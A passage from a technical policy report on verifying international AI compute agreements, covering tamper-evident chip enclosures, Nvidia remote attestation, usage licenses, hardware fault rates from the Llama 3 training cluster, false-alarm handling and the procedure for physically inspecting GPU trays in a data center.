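Retrofitting existing accelerators would be faster. The paper estimates that a small team could adapt tamper-evident enclosures within one to three years, with 2 to 10 person-years of work. A complete retrofitted system might take two to four years if it fits easily into existing data centers, or much longer if it has to wait for the chip designers. An attacker could separate add-on parts from the accelerator more easily than built-in ones, and someone could divert chips before the parts were installed. The earliest versions might rely mainly on locks,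 seals, simple sensors and security cameras. An agreement would therefore probably have to depend on detecting tampering for the next few years, whichever approach is better in the long run.

### Detection and open defection

An enclosure that only records tampering cannot destroy a working chip by mistake, and a rival cannot use it for sabotage. FlexHEG's designers would keep the tamper sensors and the disabling mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. But if a chip has to install an approved update to its rules every three months, the states that approve updates can still shut it down remotely by withholding their signatures. To prevent this, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests letting a single state extend the current rules. That state could then agree to stricter rules while secretly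 keeping its own data centers on the old ones.

Relying on detection could also make an agreement more stable. The same paper models two blocs that can either keep an agreement or race to develop AI. Neither gains by defecting first if

*V* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

Here *V* is the value of winning the race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1. The chance that the race ends in catastrophe is *d*, and *w* is the chance that the first bloc to defect would win. If *V* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as *w* is below 74 percent. If *V* is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. (The model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which probably makes defection look less tempting than it is.)

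If chips only report on their use, a bloc that catches its rival cheating can start racing at once, which keeps *w* close to 50 percent. If chips enforce the rules, a bloc that has secretly learned to defeat them can race ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. The rival might need months to remove the restrictions, so *w* could be much higher. A tamper-responsive enclosure that fails on only one side could therefore be worse for stability than a seal.

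The argument for detection depends on the other side having time to respond. The paper accepts that an agreement based only on verification would be unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage before its rivals reacted. It considered this implausible in 2025, because with nearly continuous verification the state might have only hours. But a political response can take much longer than detection. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations needed 2.9 million chip-days. An operator who openly broke the seals on a million H100s and could use them all together would finish that run in about three days. Rivals might detect the violation on the first day and still be unable to stop the run in time.

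A tamper-responsive enclosure is mainly useful for delaying this operator. At the earlier rates of 1,000 or 100 chips a day, the run would take 76 or 241 days, giving other governments months to negotiate, impose sanctions or restart their own programs. These delays assume that the operator has to open the enclosures one by one. If a firmware flaw let the operator remove the restrictions from every chip at once, it would again need only three days.

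## Remote attestation and missed check-ins in GPU fleets

FlexHEG enclosures are years away from wide use, but Nvidia already offers ways to check every GPU in a data center remotely. Owners use these checks to find faults and reassure customers. An inspector could use the results to decide which chips to examine and how soon.

### What Nvidia's tools report

The most basic tool is remote attestation. Nvidia developed it largely for confidential computing, an operating mode that hides a customer's data and code from the server's owner. The customer runs an attestation first and sends the data only if the GPU passes.

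Fleet Intelligence is a newer monitoring service, which Converge Digest (2026) reported as generally available in May 2026. The owner installs a small program on each server. It sends readings such as power use, temperature, workload and hardware errors to Nvidia's cloud, where the owner can view them. According to Nvidia, the service also runs an attestation on each GPU every day or on demand, and shows whether the GPU passed.

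Nvidia described its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software as opt-in when it announced it in December 2025, and owners have to request access to the service, which is free. Even in enrolled fleets, the service attests only Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential computing mode, according to Nvidia's installation guide. It monitors the health of the H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation, but does not attest it. Owners can still attest an H100 separately as part of confidential computing. Fleet Intelligence's results go to the owner, not to a regulator.

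A missed check-in can be a sign of tampering only if the chip was required to check in. Baker and colleagues count switching off an optional security feature as a form of tampering, and an agreement would need a similar rule for monitoring. Every registered chip would have to report on a schedule, and the operator would have to explain any that stopped. Aarne argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that governments cannot yet mandate attestation across a data center because nobody has written precise enough standards.

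### An attestation exchange, step by step

A developer's forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines the exchange for a Hopper GPU. If an inspector ran the check, it would go roughly as follows.

1. The inspector generates a nonce, which is a random number for a single use, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's driver, the software that operates the GPU, passes on the nonce and requests measurements. These are digital fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and driver, and any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
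3. The GPU signs the measurements and the nonce with its private key, which should never leave the chip.
4. The inspector checks the certificates that link this key to Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The inspector checks the signature and the nonce. A recording of yesterday's reply fails because it contains yesterday's nonce.
6. The inspector compares the measurements with reference values for approved software. Nvidia signs these values and stores them outside the customer's systems, so an intruder there cannot change them.

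The operator's server carries the messages in both directions. It can delay or discard a reply, but it cannot edit one without invalidating the signature.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* says that an attestation result includes the GPU's identity, its driver and firmware versions, and whether the measurements matched. The result also shows whether secure boot, which blocks unapproved firmware, is on and whether the GPU's debugging functions are enabled. It does not include the chip's location, how much computing the chip has done, or whether someone has opened it.

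Fleet Intelligence's other readings show more about how a chip is used, but they come from software on the operator's server. O'Gara and colleagues question whether such management software, including a component that the agent relies on, could enforce rules without giving operators an easy way to tamper. They also note that users can reset the performance counters in today's chips. A treaty would need counters that only the inspector could reset.

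### Signs of tampering and their innocent causes

Someone who monitored a whole fleet could look for several kinds of anomaly:

| Anomaly | What the operator may have done | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed check-in | Removed the chip to alter or move it | Crash, repair, firewall, network fault |
| Old or unknown firmware | Installed a version with a known flaw or without the safeguards | Late update, unsupported driver, chip left in developer mode |
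| Invalid signature | Forged or altered the report | Corrupted data, software bug |
| One identity in two places | Copied the chip's private key | Server moved, or its traffic took a new route to the internet |
| Slow reply | Moved the chip farther away, or relayed the message | Congestion, indirect route |
| Unexpectedly fast reply | Used a private line or a copied key to make the chip seem closer | Improved network route |
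| Counter that went backward | Erased part of the record of use | Power failed before the chip saved the count |
| Many chips silent together | Altered them as a group, or left the agreement | Power cut, failed switch, faulty update, outage of the monitoring service |

Most attestation failures probably have ordinary causes. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists 44 errors and mentions tampering once, alongside corruption and software bugs. For many of the errors, the first remedy is to try again, which takes an inspector almost no effort. If the measurements still don't match on a properly configured machine with supported software, the guide recommends that the owner stop using the system and find a replacement. That is sensible for an owner, but an inspector would want the failed machine kept because it may be evidence of tampering.

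The inspector needs a record of where each reply came from to detect the same identity being used in two places. Nvidia already collects the IP address and unique identity of GPUs that use its attestation service. A single change of address probably means the server moved or its network changed. If the same identity alternates between two cities every few hours, a copied key is much more likely. A careful operator would avoid this pattern by using only one copy at a time.

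Reply times can limit how far away a chip is. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. A slow reply does not show that the chip is farther away, only that it could be. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst when a measurement cannot rule out a forbidden location. Fast replies worry them more. Location estimates often rely on typical internet delays, and an operator with a private line can beat those, though not the physical limit. Many servers taking repeated measurements would make this harder. (Location checks of this sort are the subject of the US Chip Security Act.)

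Counters also have a normal range of error. If a chip saves its count to permanent memory once an hour, a power failure could erase up to an hour's worth of counting, but it would not explain a count that falls by a week's worth of computing.

When many chips miss check-ins together, what they have in common can help identify the cause. If they share a network switch, the switch has probably failed. If they belong to unrelated companies, the fault probably lies with the monitoring service. Intel's attestation service relies on Nvidia's to check GPUs. Intel warns that its service returns no result when Nvidia's is unavailable, and that a long delay can cause the nonce to expire.

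A routine firmware update can look like a tampering campaign, since in both cases small groups of chips go offline in turn for an hour or so. After a real update, the chips should report the new version. Chips that come back online with their old firmware, and for which the operator has no repair records, would be good candidates for inspection.

### "All OK" signals and licenses

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes an "all OK" signal as protection against theft. The signal would also be useful to an inspector. Each accelerator would send it frequently, and someone would investigate any accelerator that failed to send it on time.

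An "all OK" signal is safer than an alarm that sounds only when something goes wrong. An operator can block that kind of alarm by cutting the cable, whereas interrupting an "all OK" signal raises the alarm. The operator also cannot fake the signal without the chip's key. The signal works with enclosures that erase the key when tampered with, because a chip without its key can no longer sign.

But the signal does not stop anyone from using the chip, whereas an expired usage license would. O'Gara and colleagues describe how to prevent the obvious ways of cheating with licenses. The license provider signs each license so that the operator cannot write its own. Each license names one chip, so the operator cannot share it among several. It also carries a number, so the chip can reject an old license. A secure clock in the chip would stop the operator from saving up licenses and using them all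 at once.

The provider could issue a new license only after receiving evidence that the chip had followed the rules. An operator that refused to report would then lose its computing power when its current license expired. If licenses last 30 days, an operator with 50,000 H100s that stops cooperating just after a renewal can still complete 52 percent of a run of 10^26 operations, compared with 12 percent if licenses last 7 days. An operator with a million H100s could complete about 35 percent even with a one-day license. The largest fleets would therefore need very short licenses, or licenses that each cover only a small amount of computing.

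Licenses could also help with smuggled chips, which inspectors cannot find by sampling from a register. Baker and colleagues point out that a hidden data center would soon become useless if its chips needed regular confirmation of compliance. But older chips without the feature would keep working, and so would any chip whose license check the operator had defeated.

Under a licensing scheme, an outage at the license provider or a political dispute could shut down honest operators. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a small, known group of the operator's own chips issues the licenses and the inspector monitors all communication with that group. The inspector can see how many licenses the operator issues but cannot refuse one. The operator could therefore still license a prohibited run, but not in secret.

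### Daily check-ins compared with quarterly visits

In the earlier example, an operator alters 1,000 chips a day and needs 76 days to finish its run, so inspectors who visit every 90 days could easily miss it. Suppose altering a chip keeps it offline for more than a day.

With daily check-ins, the first chips miss a check-in by the end of day 1. If the inspectors give the operator three days to explain and then take a week to arrive, they get there on day 11. By then the operator has altered about 11,000 chips but finished only 2 percent of the run. If the inspectors had instead arrived on day 45, halfway between quarterly visits, the run would have been 35 percent complete.

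This speed depends on the inspector deciding that missed check-ins warrant a visit. If a healthy fleet of 50,000 chips produces dozens of missed check-ins every day, the first thousand chips the operator alters will still stand out. An operator that alters only 20 chips a day may go unnoticed, but it would need more than 500 days to finish the run.

A technician can alter a chip without causing a missed check-in if the work takes less time than the gap between check-ins. In the earlier example, the work took one hour per chip. If every check-in comes at noon, a technician who starts at one o'clock will finish long before the next one. Random timing helps, as it does for inspection visits. With challenges at random times averaging one a day, a chip that is offline for an hour has a 4 percent chance of missing one, so 1,000 alterations would produce about 41 misses. With an average of one challenge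 an hour, they would produce about 630. An alteration made through a firmware flaw while the chip keeps running might produce none.

### Sites that cannot send messages

O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading developers want to protect their models by air-gapping their computers, or disconnecting them from outside networks. An air-gapped chip cannot check in, so a missed check-in doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with it.

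Some of the tools work without a connection. *Technical Options* notes that Nvidia supports attestation at air-gapped sites, using a table of the chips' public keys stored on site. According to Nvidia (2026), the Fleet Intelligence agent has an offline mode that writes its readings to local files. Both help owners check their own machines. But an operator who wanted to cheat could edit the agent's readings before an inspector saw them, and could delete a signed attestation report, though not edit it.

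Delivering the nonces is also difficult. If an inspector left 90 of them behind, one for each day until the next visit, the operator could have every chip sign all 90 replies on the first day and then alter the chips. The nonces therefore have to arrive one at a time, perhaps over a link that carries data only into the building. Even then, a chip that was offline on Tuesday could sign Tuesday's reply on Friday.

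To prevent backdating, the site could be allowed to send the inspector a short message each day, containing a 32-byte digital fingerprint of all the day's replies and the number of chips that did not reply. Adding a reply later would change the fingerprint, and inspectors would discover a false count at their next visit when they checked the count against the stored replies. A year of these fingerprints comes to less than 12 kilobytes, far too little to carry a large model's weights. Baker and colleagues similarly propose letting the operator physically limit monitoring devices' communications to agreed amounts and contents.

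If the operator allows no outgoing messages, the inspector will learn of a missed check-in only at the next visit. That wait is as long as it would be without check-ins, so the site would need more frequent visits or permanent staff.

### Why chips that pass still need inspecting

When a chip misses a check-in, inspectors at least know where to look. A valid message may be of little use to them if the operator has extracted the chip's signing key, because another computer can then use the key to report approved firmware while the altered chip works on a prohibited run. The graduate student's attack on Intel's security module showed that breaking hardware security does not always take a state's resources.

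Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an operator has altered some of its chips, and a 50 percent chance that an operator who did so could forge the altered chips' messages. If every chip passes, the chance of tampering falls to about 5 percent. A year of daily passes would leave it at about 5 percent, because a forgery method that works on the first day will probably keep working.

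If someone copies a chip's key, Nvidia can revoke the key's certificate, and messages signed with the key will then fail verification. Nvidia's system can also put the certificate on hold, which produces a warning and might suit cases where an inspector has suspicions but no proof. Both steps require someone to notice the copy first. A physical inspection is one chance to do so, because nothing else should be answering challenges with a chip's key while the chip is disconnected on an inspector's bench. An operator who knows which chip the inspector has taken can switch off the copy, so this check would mostly catch careless operators.

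Attestation alone may be enough when an operator cannot open its chips or would not risk doing so. It can check the whole fleet every day for outdated firmware, missing chips and disabled safeguards. Baker and colleagues conclude that random inspections are still necessary against an operator with a state's resources, unless the chip's secure boot is tamper-proof.

Those inspections must include chips that have never missed a check-in. If inspectors examined only suspicious chips, an operator with extracted keys could keep its altered chips reporting normally, and none would be examined. Suppose inspectors have time to examine 300 chips, the operator has altered 1 percent of a large fleet, and the altered chips pass every remote check. If the inspectors examine 200 chips that went silent, all of them false alarms, and a random sample of 100 from the rest, they have a 63 percent chance of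 finding an altered chip, provided that they can recognize one. If they had no false alarms to investigate and chose all 300 at random, the chance would be 95 percent.

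## Hardware faults in the Llama 3 training cluster and the problem of false alarms

Chips also stop responding, miscalculate and break down in data centers where no one has tampered with them. The more often this happens, the less an inspector can conclude from a single incident. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to upgrade firmware. It attributed about 78 percent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

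| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| GPU's on-chip memory | 19 | 5% |
| GPU's system processor | 17 | 4% |
| Silent data corruption (wrong results with no error message) | 6 | 1% |
| GPU's thermal interface or sensor | 6 | 1% |
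| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

(The paper prints 30.1 percent for faulty GPUs, but 148 is 35 percent of 419.)

The chips in a training job work in step, so one failed GPU can stop all the others. Meta's software handled almost every interruption automatically, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, would rather isolate suspect machines quickly than find the exact fault, because thousands of GPUs can sit idle during the search (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). An inspector needs to know why a chip failed, but the operator's logs may not show this because the operator only needs to get the job running again.

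### The odds that a fault is tampering

The 419 unexpected interruptions average 7.8 a day. At the same rate, a million chips would produce about 470 a day, or 173,000 a year. If an operator had altered 1,000 of those chips, and each caused one suspicious event that year, tampering would account for about 0.6 percent of all events. An inspector who investigated 100 events at random would have a 44 percent chance of including at least one caused by tampering.

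The inspector could instead watch for a rise in the total number of events, but the altered chips would raise it by only 0.6 percent, so the inspector would have to know the normal rate to well within 1 percent. Meta's 419 interruptions are too few to estimate the rate that precisely, because chance variation alone leaves an uncertainty of about 5 percent, or more than 8,000 events a year.

The normal interruption rate also changes over time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. For a million chips, the difference is 68,000 interruptions a year, 68 times what the tampering would add. Faulty GPUs caused only 7 percent of the interruptions in the later job, partly because Meta had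 become quicker to remove misbehaving chips. The paper also gives a failure rate of one every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Per chip, that is nearly three times the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, though the two figures may not count failures in the same way.

Sorting events by cause helps a little. At the Llama 3 rate, a million chips would produce only about 2,500 cases of silent data corruption a year. If 1,000 altered chips each caused one more, tampering would account for 29 percent of the cases. But the 2,500 figure is based on only six events. The later Meta job implies about 5,700 cases a year, though its category also includes other numerical errors. An extra 1,000 cases would therefore still fit within the uncertainty.

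Inspectors could also compare chips with one another. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) suggests comparing each GPU's fault rate with the fleet average to catch failing chips early. This works well on machines that fail repeatedly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. An earlier Meta study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), found 40 "lemon" servers that repeatedly caused jobs to fail but that ordinary health checks had missed. An altered chip that causes one odd event a year would not stand out in such a comparison.

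### Innocent causes of suspicious signs

Hardware faults are common enough to hide a tampering campaign. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) includes a 160-day record from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, in which an average of 3.83 percent of the eight-GPU servers were faulty at any time. The share was above 7 percent for 1 percent of the time. In a fleet of a million chips, the average rate would mean about 4,800 faulty servers holding 38,000 chips, most of them healthy but out of use because of a fault elsewhere in the server. An operator that took 1,000 chips offline to alter them would barely change these figures.

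Silent data corruption can cause false alarms in any check that repeats a computation and compares the results, such as Shavit's test of training transcripts, because a mismatch could mean either that the operator falsified a record or that a chip made a mistake. Baker and colleagues call hardware errors very rare, citing studies that found at most 1 and 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. The six corruptions in the Llama 3 job work out at about 280 per billion GPU-hours. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

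Baker and colleagues recommend repeating any computation that gives a very different result. Repetition resolves a transient error, such as one caused by a cosmic ray, but a defective chip may make the same mistake again or work correctly during testing. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind one such error, and Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of such faults in its clusters. A chip that gave a wrong answer and then passed its tests may therefore be defective without having been tampered with. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes a feature that repeats a random sample of a chip's calculations during normal work and has found defective chips that every other test had missed.

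Frequent firmware upgrades can also cause false alarms. Automated maintenance, including firmware upgrades, interrupted the Llama 3 job at least once a day. During an upgrade, some chips still have the old version and would fail a comparison with the new one. Testing can also change a chip's settings. At ByteDance, a diagnostic tool removed a limit that engineers had placed on the chips' clock frequency, and the chips then ran too slowly. An inspector who compared settings before and after the test would have found an unintended change.

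Physical signs of tampering are no easier to interpret. An accelerator warms and cools as jobs start and stop, and over several years this could crack a seal or lift its edge. Engineers would have to measure how often that happens before an inspector could treat a damaged seal as evidence of tampering.

Repairs also leave marks. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes data center machines with over 100 replaceable parts each, and technicians may have to try several repairs before a machine passes its tests. Some repairs resemble the first steps of an attack. To fix a GPU's thermal interface, the layer that carries heat from the chip to its cooler, a technician must remove the cooler and expose the chip package. Seals are therefore most useful on parts that technicians never need to open.

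### Repairs, spares and missing chips

An operator can use ordinary repairs to hide tampering. It can destroy altered chips and blame a fault, report them as broken and run them in another building, or alter healthy chips while they are supposedly being repaired. Companies also often take healthy machines out of service for legitimate reasons. When ByteDance cannot quickly tell which machine is at fault, it removes a whole group, typically eight machines of which only one or two are faulty.

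Many broken parts also leave the site. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. If those rates apply to servers, a fleet of a million chips would have 2,500 to 6,250 failures a month. Keeping every failed chip until an inspector has seen it, as the IAEA's treatment of nuclear waste suggests, would therefore need detailed rules:

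- The operator reports each failure within a day or so, before it knows which chips the inspectors will choose.
- Staff put the failed chip in a sealed container on site, under a camera, until the inspectors release it.
- If the chip has to go to the supplier, the supplier confirms its arrival and records what it repaired or replaced. Chips that the supplier scraps stay available for inspection.
- Spare chips go on the register too. Otherwise, the operator could keep a stock of clean ones to show to inspectors.
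- Repaired chips prove their identity and firmware before they return to service. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs in which every repaired server already has to pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours, so this check would add little delay.

Inspectors cannot use a cryptographic key to identify a dead chip, so an operator could hand over a different dead chip with a copied label. Inspectors would need another way to identify the chip, such as detailed photographs of its package from the factory.

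If all 268 of the GPU-related interruptions in the Llama 3 job had led to a discarded chip, Meta would have lost the job's GPUs at a rate of 11 percent a year. The true figure is probably much lower, because a restart clears many faults. Even at 11 percent, an operator with a million chips would discard about 110,000 a year, and inspectors would not have to examine them all. If the operator hid 1,000 altered chips among them, a random sample of 330 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If the same 1,000 chips were in the working fleet instead, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. An operator that reports its altered chips as broken therefore makes them easier to find, provided that it has to keep its failed chips.

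An operator will sometimes report that a chip is lost. An agreement could tolerate a few losses, but a dishonest operator would use the whole allowance. If the allowance were 0.1 percent a year, an operator with a million chips could hide 4,000 of them over four years. By Shavit's arithmetic, that is about enough to train a trillion-parameter model in a year. The agreement should therefore limit total losses over its whole life, and set that limit well below the number of chips needed for a serious violation.

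### Examining suspicious chips twice

Inspectors who examine a random sample will also get false alarms. If they examine 300 chips per visit and the examination wrongly flags 1 percent of untouched chips, they should expect three false alarms on average, and an honest operator has a 95 percent chance of at least one. If the operator had altered 1 percent of its chips and the examination always recognized them, the inspectors should expect about six flagged chips. But an honest operator would also have six or more in about one visit out of 12, so the number of flagged chips alone does not reliably show whether the operator tampered with any.

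A second, more thorough examination of the flagged chips helps much more. In the table, we assume that this examination wrongly identifies 1 percent of untouched chips as altered and correctly identifies 90 percent of altered ones.

| | Honest operator | Operator that altered 1% of its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips flagged by the first examination | 3 | 6 |
| Chips confirmed by the second | 0.03 | 2.7 |
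| Chance of at least one confirmed chip | 3% | 93% |

The second examination cuts false alarms by 99 percent, while the chance of catching the dishonest operator falls only from 95 to 93 percent. It takes little work because inspectors re-examine only a handful of chips. An honest operator with monthly inspections would still have a 30 percent chance of at least one confirmed false alarm in a year, so an agreement should not collapse over one confirmed chip. Three in a single visit would be much stronger evidence of tampering, since an honest operator would have that many about once in 200,000 visits.

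Google uses a two-stage test of this kind to find silent data corruption. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), engineers repeated about 0.25 percent of the steps in a training run because the results looked suspicious, and only 6 percent of those repeats revealed genuine hardware corruption. Google can tolerate a first test with 94 percent false alarms because repeating a step takes little compute. An inspector who has to send each suspicious chip to a laboratory needs a first test with fewer false alarms.

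These figures depend on the two examinations making different mistakes. If heat has lifted the edge of a seal, looking at the seal again will produce the same false alarm. The second examination should check something else, for instance whether X-rays of the chip match those of an untouched chip from the same batch. A faulty batch of seals could also produce many false alarms at once, which would make the figure of one in 200,000 far too optimistic.

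Cankaya recommends testing a verification system before anyone relies on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. Examining 2,500 chips from ordinary data centers that have not been tampered with would measure a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to within about 0.2 percentage points. The chips should have been in use for years, because new ones would show little damage from heat or repairs.

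### When the operator blames a malfunction

An operator that has altered its chips can give the same explanation as an honest one, and the technical evidence may fit either case. Over one month, ByteDance investigated 62 crashes in large jobs that all involved an illegal attempt to access memory. Hardware or other infrastructure caused 21, and mistakes in users' code caused 41. Some faults are never explained. Salpekar and colleagues list the cause of 7 of 678 interruptions as unknown, even though Meta had full access to its machines and strong reasons to find out. At that rate, a million chips would produce about 1,100 unexplained events a year, slightly more than the 1,000 altered chips in the earlier example.

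An inspector cannot punish all of these events or excuse them all. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree in advance on a series of investigative steps, each revealing more than the last, that reliably ends in a finding of "either technical error, or malice". Meta's unexplained faults suggest that some investigations will reach neither finding, so an agreement would also need to limit the number of unexplained events allowed.

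Cankaya proposes a budget for faults for a different reason. In this design, the inspector's equipment works inside the operator's data center and may send out only agreed information. Each deliberate fault could leak one bit of the operator's secrets, so too many faults would cast suspicion on the inspector. The budget could also discourage both sides from passing off misconduct as malfunctions.

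The design also treats different kinds of failed checks differently. An operator that cannot produce the data behind an earlier digital fingerprint fails the check outright. If the data exists but repeating the computation gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false record or a technical problem. A similar rule would suit broken chips. Failing to produce a broken chip would count as a violation, beyond any agreed allowance for losses, so that the operator would gain nothing by destroying the evidence. Unexplained marks on a chip would lead to an investigation.

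Cankaya does not specify what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question. Baker and colleagues, writing for RAND, suggest five responses to ambiguous findings, in increasing order of severity:

1. **Ask for an explanation.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides could settle many cases, as in earlier arms control agreements.
2. **Investigate the suspicious area more closely.** Inspectors could take more random samples there. After one confirmed chip, they might examine another 300. An honest operator would have a 97 percent chance of no further confirmed chips, while one that had altered 1 percent of its chips would have only a 7 percent chance. The IAEA does something comparable when it measures a plant's entire stock of nuclear material again.
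3. **Use more intrusive methods.** More people could see the operator's confidential records, starting with its own employees and ending, if necessary, with the inspectors.
4. **Pause the computing.** In an emergency, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips. This stops any violation on those chips but is expensive. At $2 an hour for each H100, a price Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, a pause on 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day.
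5. **Impose part of a penalty.** This discourages an operator from building up a serious violation out of many small, ambiguous ones.

Honest operators would sometimes incur a partial penalty, so its size matters. Suppose each confirmed chip incurred a tenth of the full penalty. With monthly inspections and the error rates above, an honest operator would incur an average of 3.6 percent of the full penalty a year. An operator that had altered 1 percent of its chips would reach the full penalty after about four inspections, even if it blamed a malfunction every time.

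## Inspecting accelerators inside a working data center

To determine whether a chip is broken, altered or untouched, inspectors eventually have to open a machine that the operator is using. A current example is Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators that work closely together. Nvidia's *Hardware* describes the company's own GB200 version, which has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two ordinary processors. Nine other trays hold the switches that link the GPUs. The trays plug into a block of copper cables at the back of the rack and draw power from a shared metal bar. Pipes carry liquid to "cold plates" on top of the processors, and fans cool everything else.

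An inspector can't just pull out a chip. It is more practical to pull out the whole tray, but even with the tray open, the cold plates hide the GPUs.

### From the draw to the restart

Baker sketched how inspections for tampering could work, to show that methods from nuclear arms control would carry over to AI chips. Inspectors would arrive on a random date at short notice, name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, and check those chips for tampering once the operator gives them access. Inspections would start soon after the chips are manufactured and cover storage sites as well as data centers. Baker would also add video surveillance and human sources, meaning tips and staff interviews, as further layers of defense.

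Short notice matters because an operator could use a longer warning to hide evidence. The IAEA can visit with two hours' notice in states that have an Additional Protocol, compared with the older standard of 24 hours. If 125 technicians could each replace one altered chip an hour with a clean one, they could replace 3,000 chips in 24 hours but only 250 in two.

A data center with 50,000 GPUs would hold them in 12,500 trays of four, across about 694 racks. A random sample of 300 GPUs would come from almost 300 different trays. Inspectors should open all of these trays rather than save work by opening only 75 and examining all four GPUs in each, because an operator who expected that shortcut would alter whole trays. If 1 percent of trays contained altered GPUs, a sample of 75 trays would have a 53 percent chance of including at least one such tray, compared with 95 percent for 300 trays. Inspectors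 should also examine every GPU in the 300 trays, which takes little extra time and catches an operator who altered only one GPU per tray.

Before saying which trays they will inspect, the inspectors stop staff from moving hardware. Baker would post inspectors at the exits of the building and of rooms they have not yet searched, to check whatever staff carry out. Operators would also have to keep chips for a minimum period after delivery, so that they could not always claim that the chips in question had just left. Computing should continue during the freeze, because shutting down the whole building would cost $2.4 million a day at $2 per GPU-hour, the H100 price used earlier.

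Opening 300 trays takes days, and an operator who saw the full list on the first morning could tamper with the evidence in trays near the end. The inspectors could instead hand over the list in a sealed envelope and name each tray only when a team is ready to open it. The operator can open the envelope at the end and confirm that the inspectors did not choose trays along the way to learn its secrets.

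A tray gets its power and coolant from the rack, so digital checks are easiest before anyone removes it. Each GPU attests to its identity and firmware, and the inspectors read its log. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* gives the next steps for a similar rack. A trained technician switches off the tray, disconnects its cables and slides it onto a lift. Compressed air then drives out the coolant in about five minutes, and nitrogen fills the empty channels. The technician records the date, the nitrogen pressure and their name on a tag.

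The inspectors compare the serial numbers on the parts with the ones the GPUs reported. They photograph the seals and look for parts that someone has added, removed or replaced. To see the GPUs, technicians have to lift off the cold plates and later replace the material that carries heat between each chip and its plate. The inspectors can then compare the tray with a reference tray that both sides picked at random at the factory and sealed. They also need the tray's repair history and the manufacturer's list of design changes, because a tray that nobody has tampered with can also differ from the reference.

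The technician reinstalls the tray by reversing the removal steps. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* describes refilling the tray, clearing air from the cooling loop and checking the connectors. A tray with a damaged or dirty connector must not go back into the rack. Nvidia sells software that can then automatically test the processors, memory, storage, network connections and firmware versions of a single tray or a whole rack. The inspectors repeat the identity check to confirm that the same GPUs have returned.

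Some trays will break soon after an inspection, and the operator may blame the inspectors. If each GPU has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, about one of the 1,200 GPUs in the opened trays would have failed within a week anyway. An agreement could avoid these disputes by requiring compensation to the operator for any failure within a set period, whatever the cause.

### Chips per day and computing lost

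The times below are assumptions, except the five minutes for draining. For comparison, Tom's Hardware reports that a factory worker took about two and a half hours to assemble a tray of this generation. The time for the surface examination applies only if technicians can open a tray without draining it.

| | Surface examination | Full examination |
|---|---|---|
| Digital checks, shutdown and removal | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
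| Draining and filling with nitrogen | – | 15 minutes |
| Serial numbers, seals and boards | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Removing cold plates and X-raying GPUs | – | 75 minutes |
| Rebuilding the tray | – | 60 minutes |
| Returning the tray to the rack | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Automated tests | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| **Total** | **2 hours** | **5 hours** |
| Trays per team in an eight-hour day | 8 | 2 |
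| GPU-hours lost for 300 trays, if only the tray stops | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| GPU-hours lost for 300 trays, if the whole rack stops | 43,200 | 108,000 |

Each team of two inspectors and two of the operator's technicians starts on the next tray while the tests run. Ten teams would need about four days (75 inspector-days) for 300 surface examinations and 15 days (300 inspector-days) for 300 full ones. For comparison, Baker cites an IAEA estimate that a full inventory at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, or as many as 140 inspector-days. Over a working year of 220 days, each inspector could complete 880 surface examinations or 220 full ones, so Shavit's assumption of 1,000 chips a year is realistic only for surface examinations.

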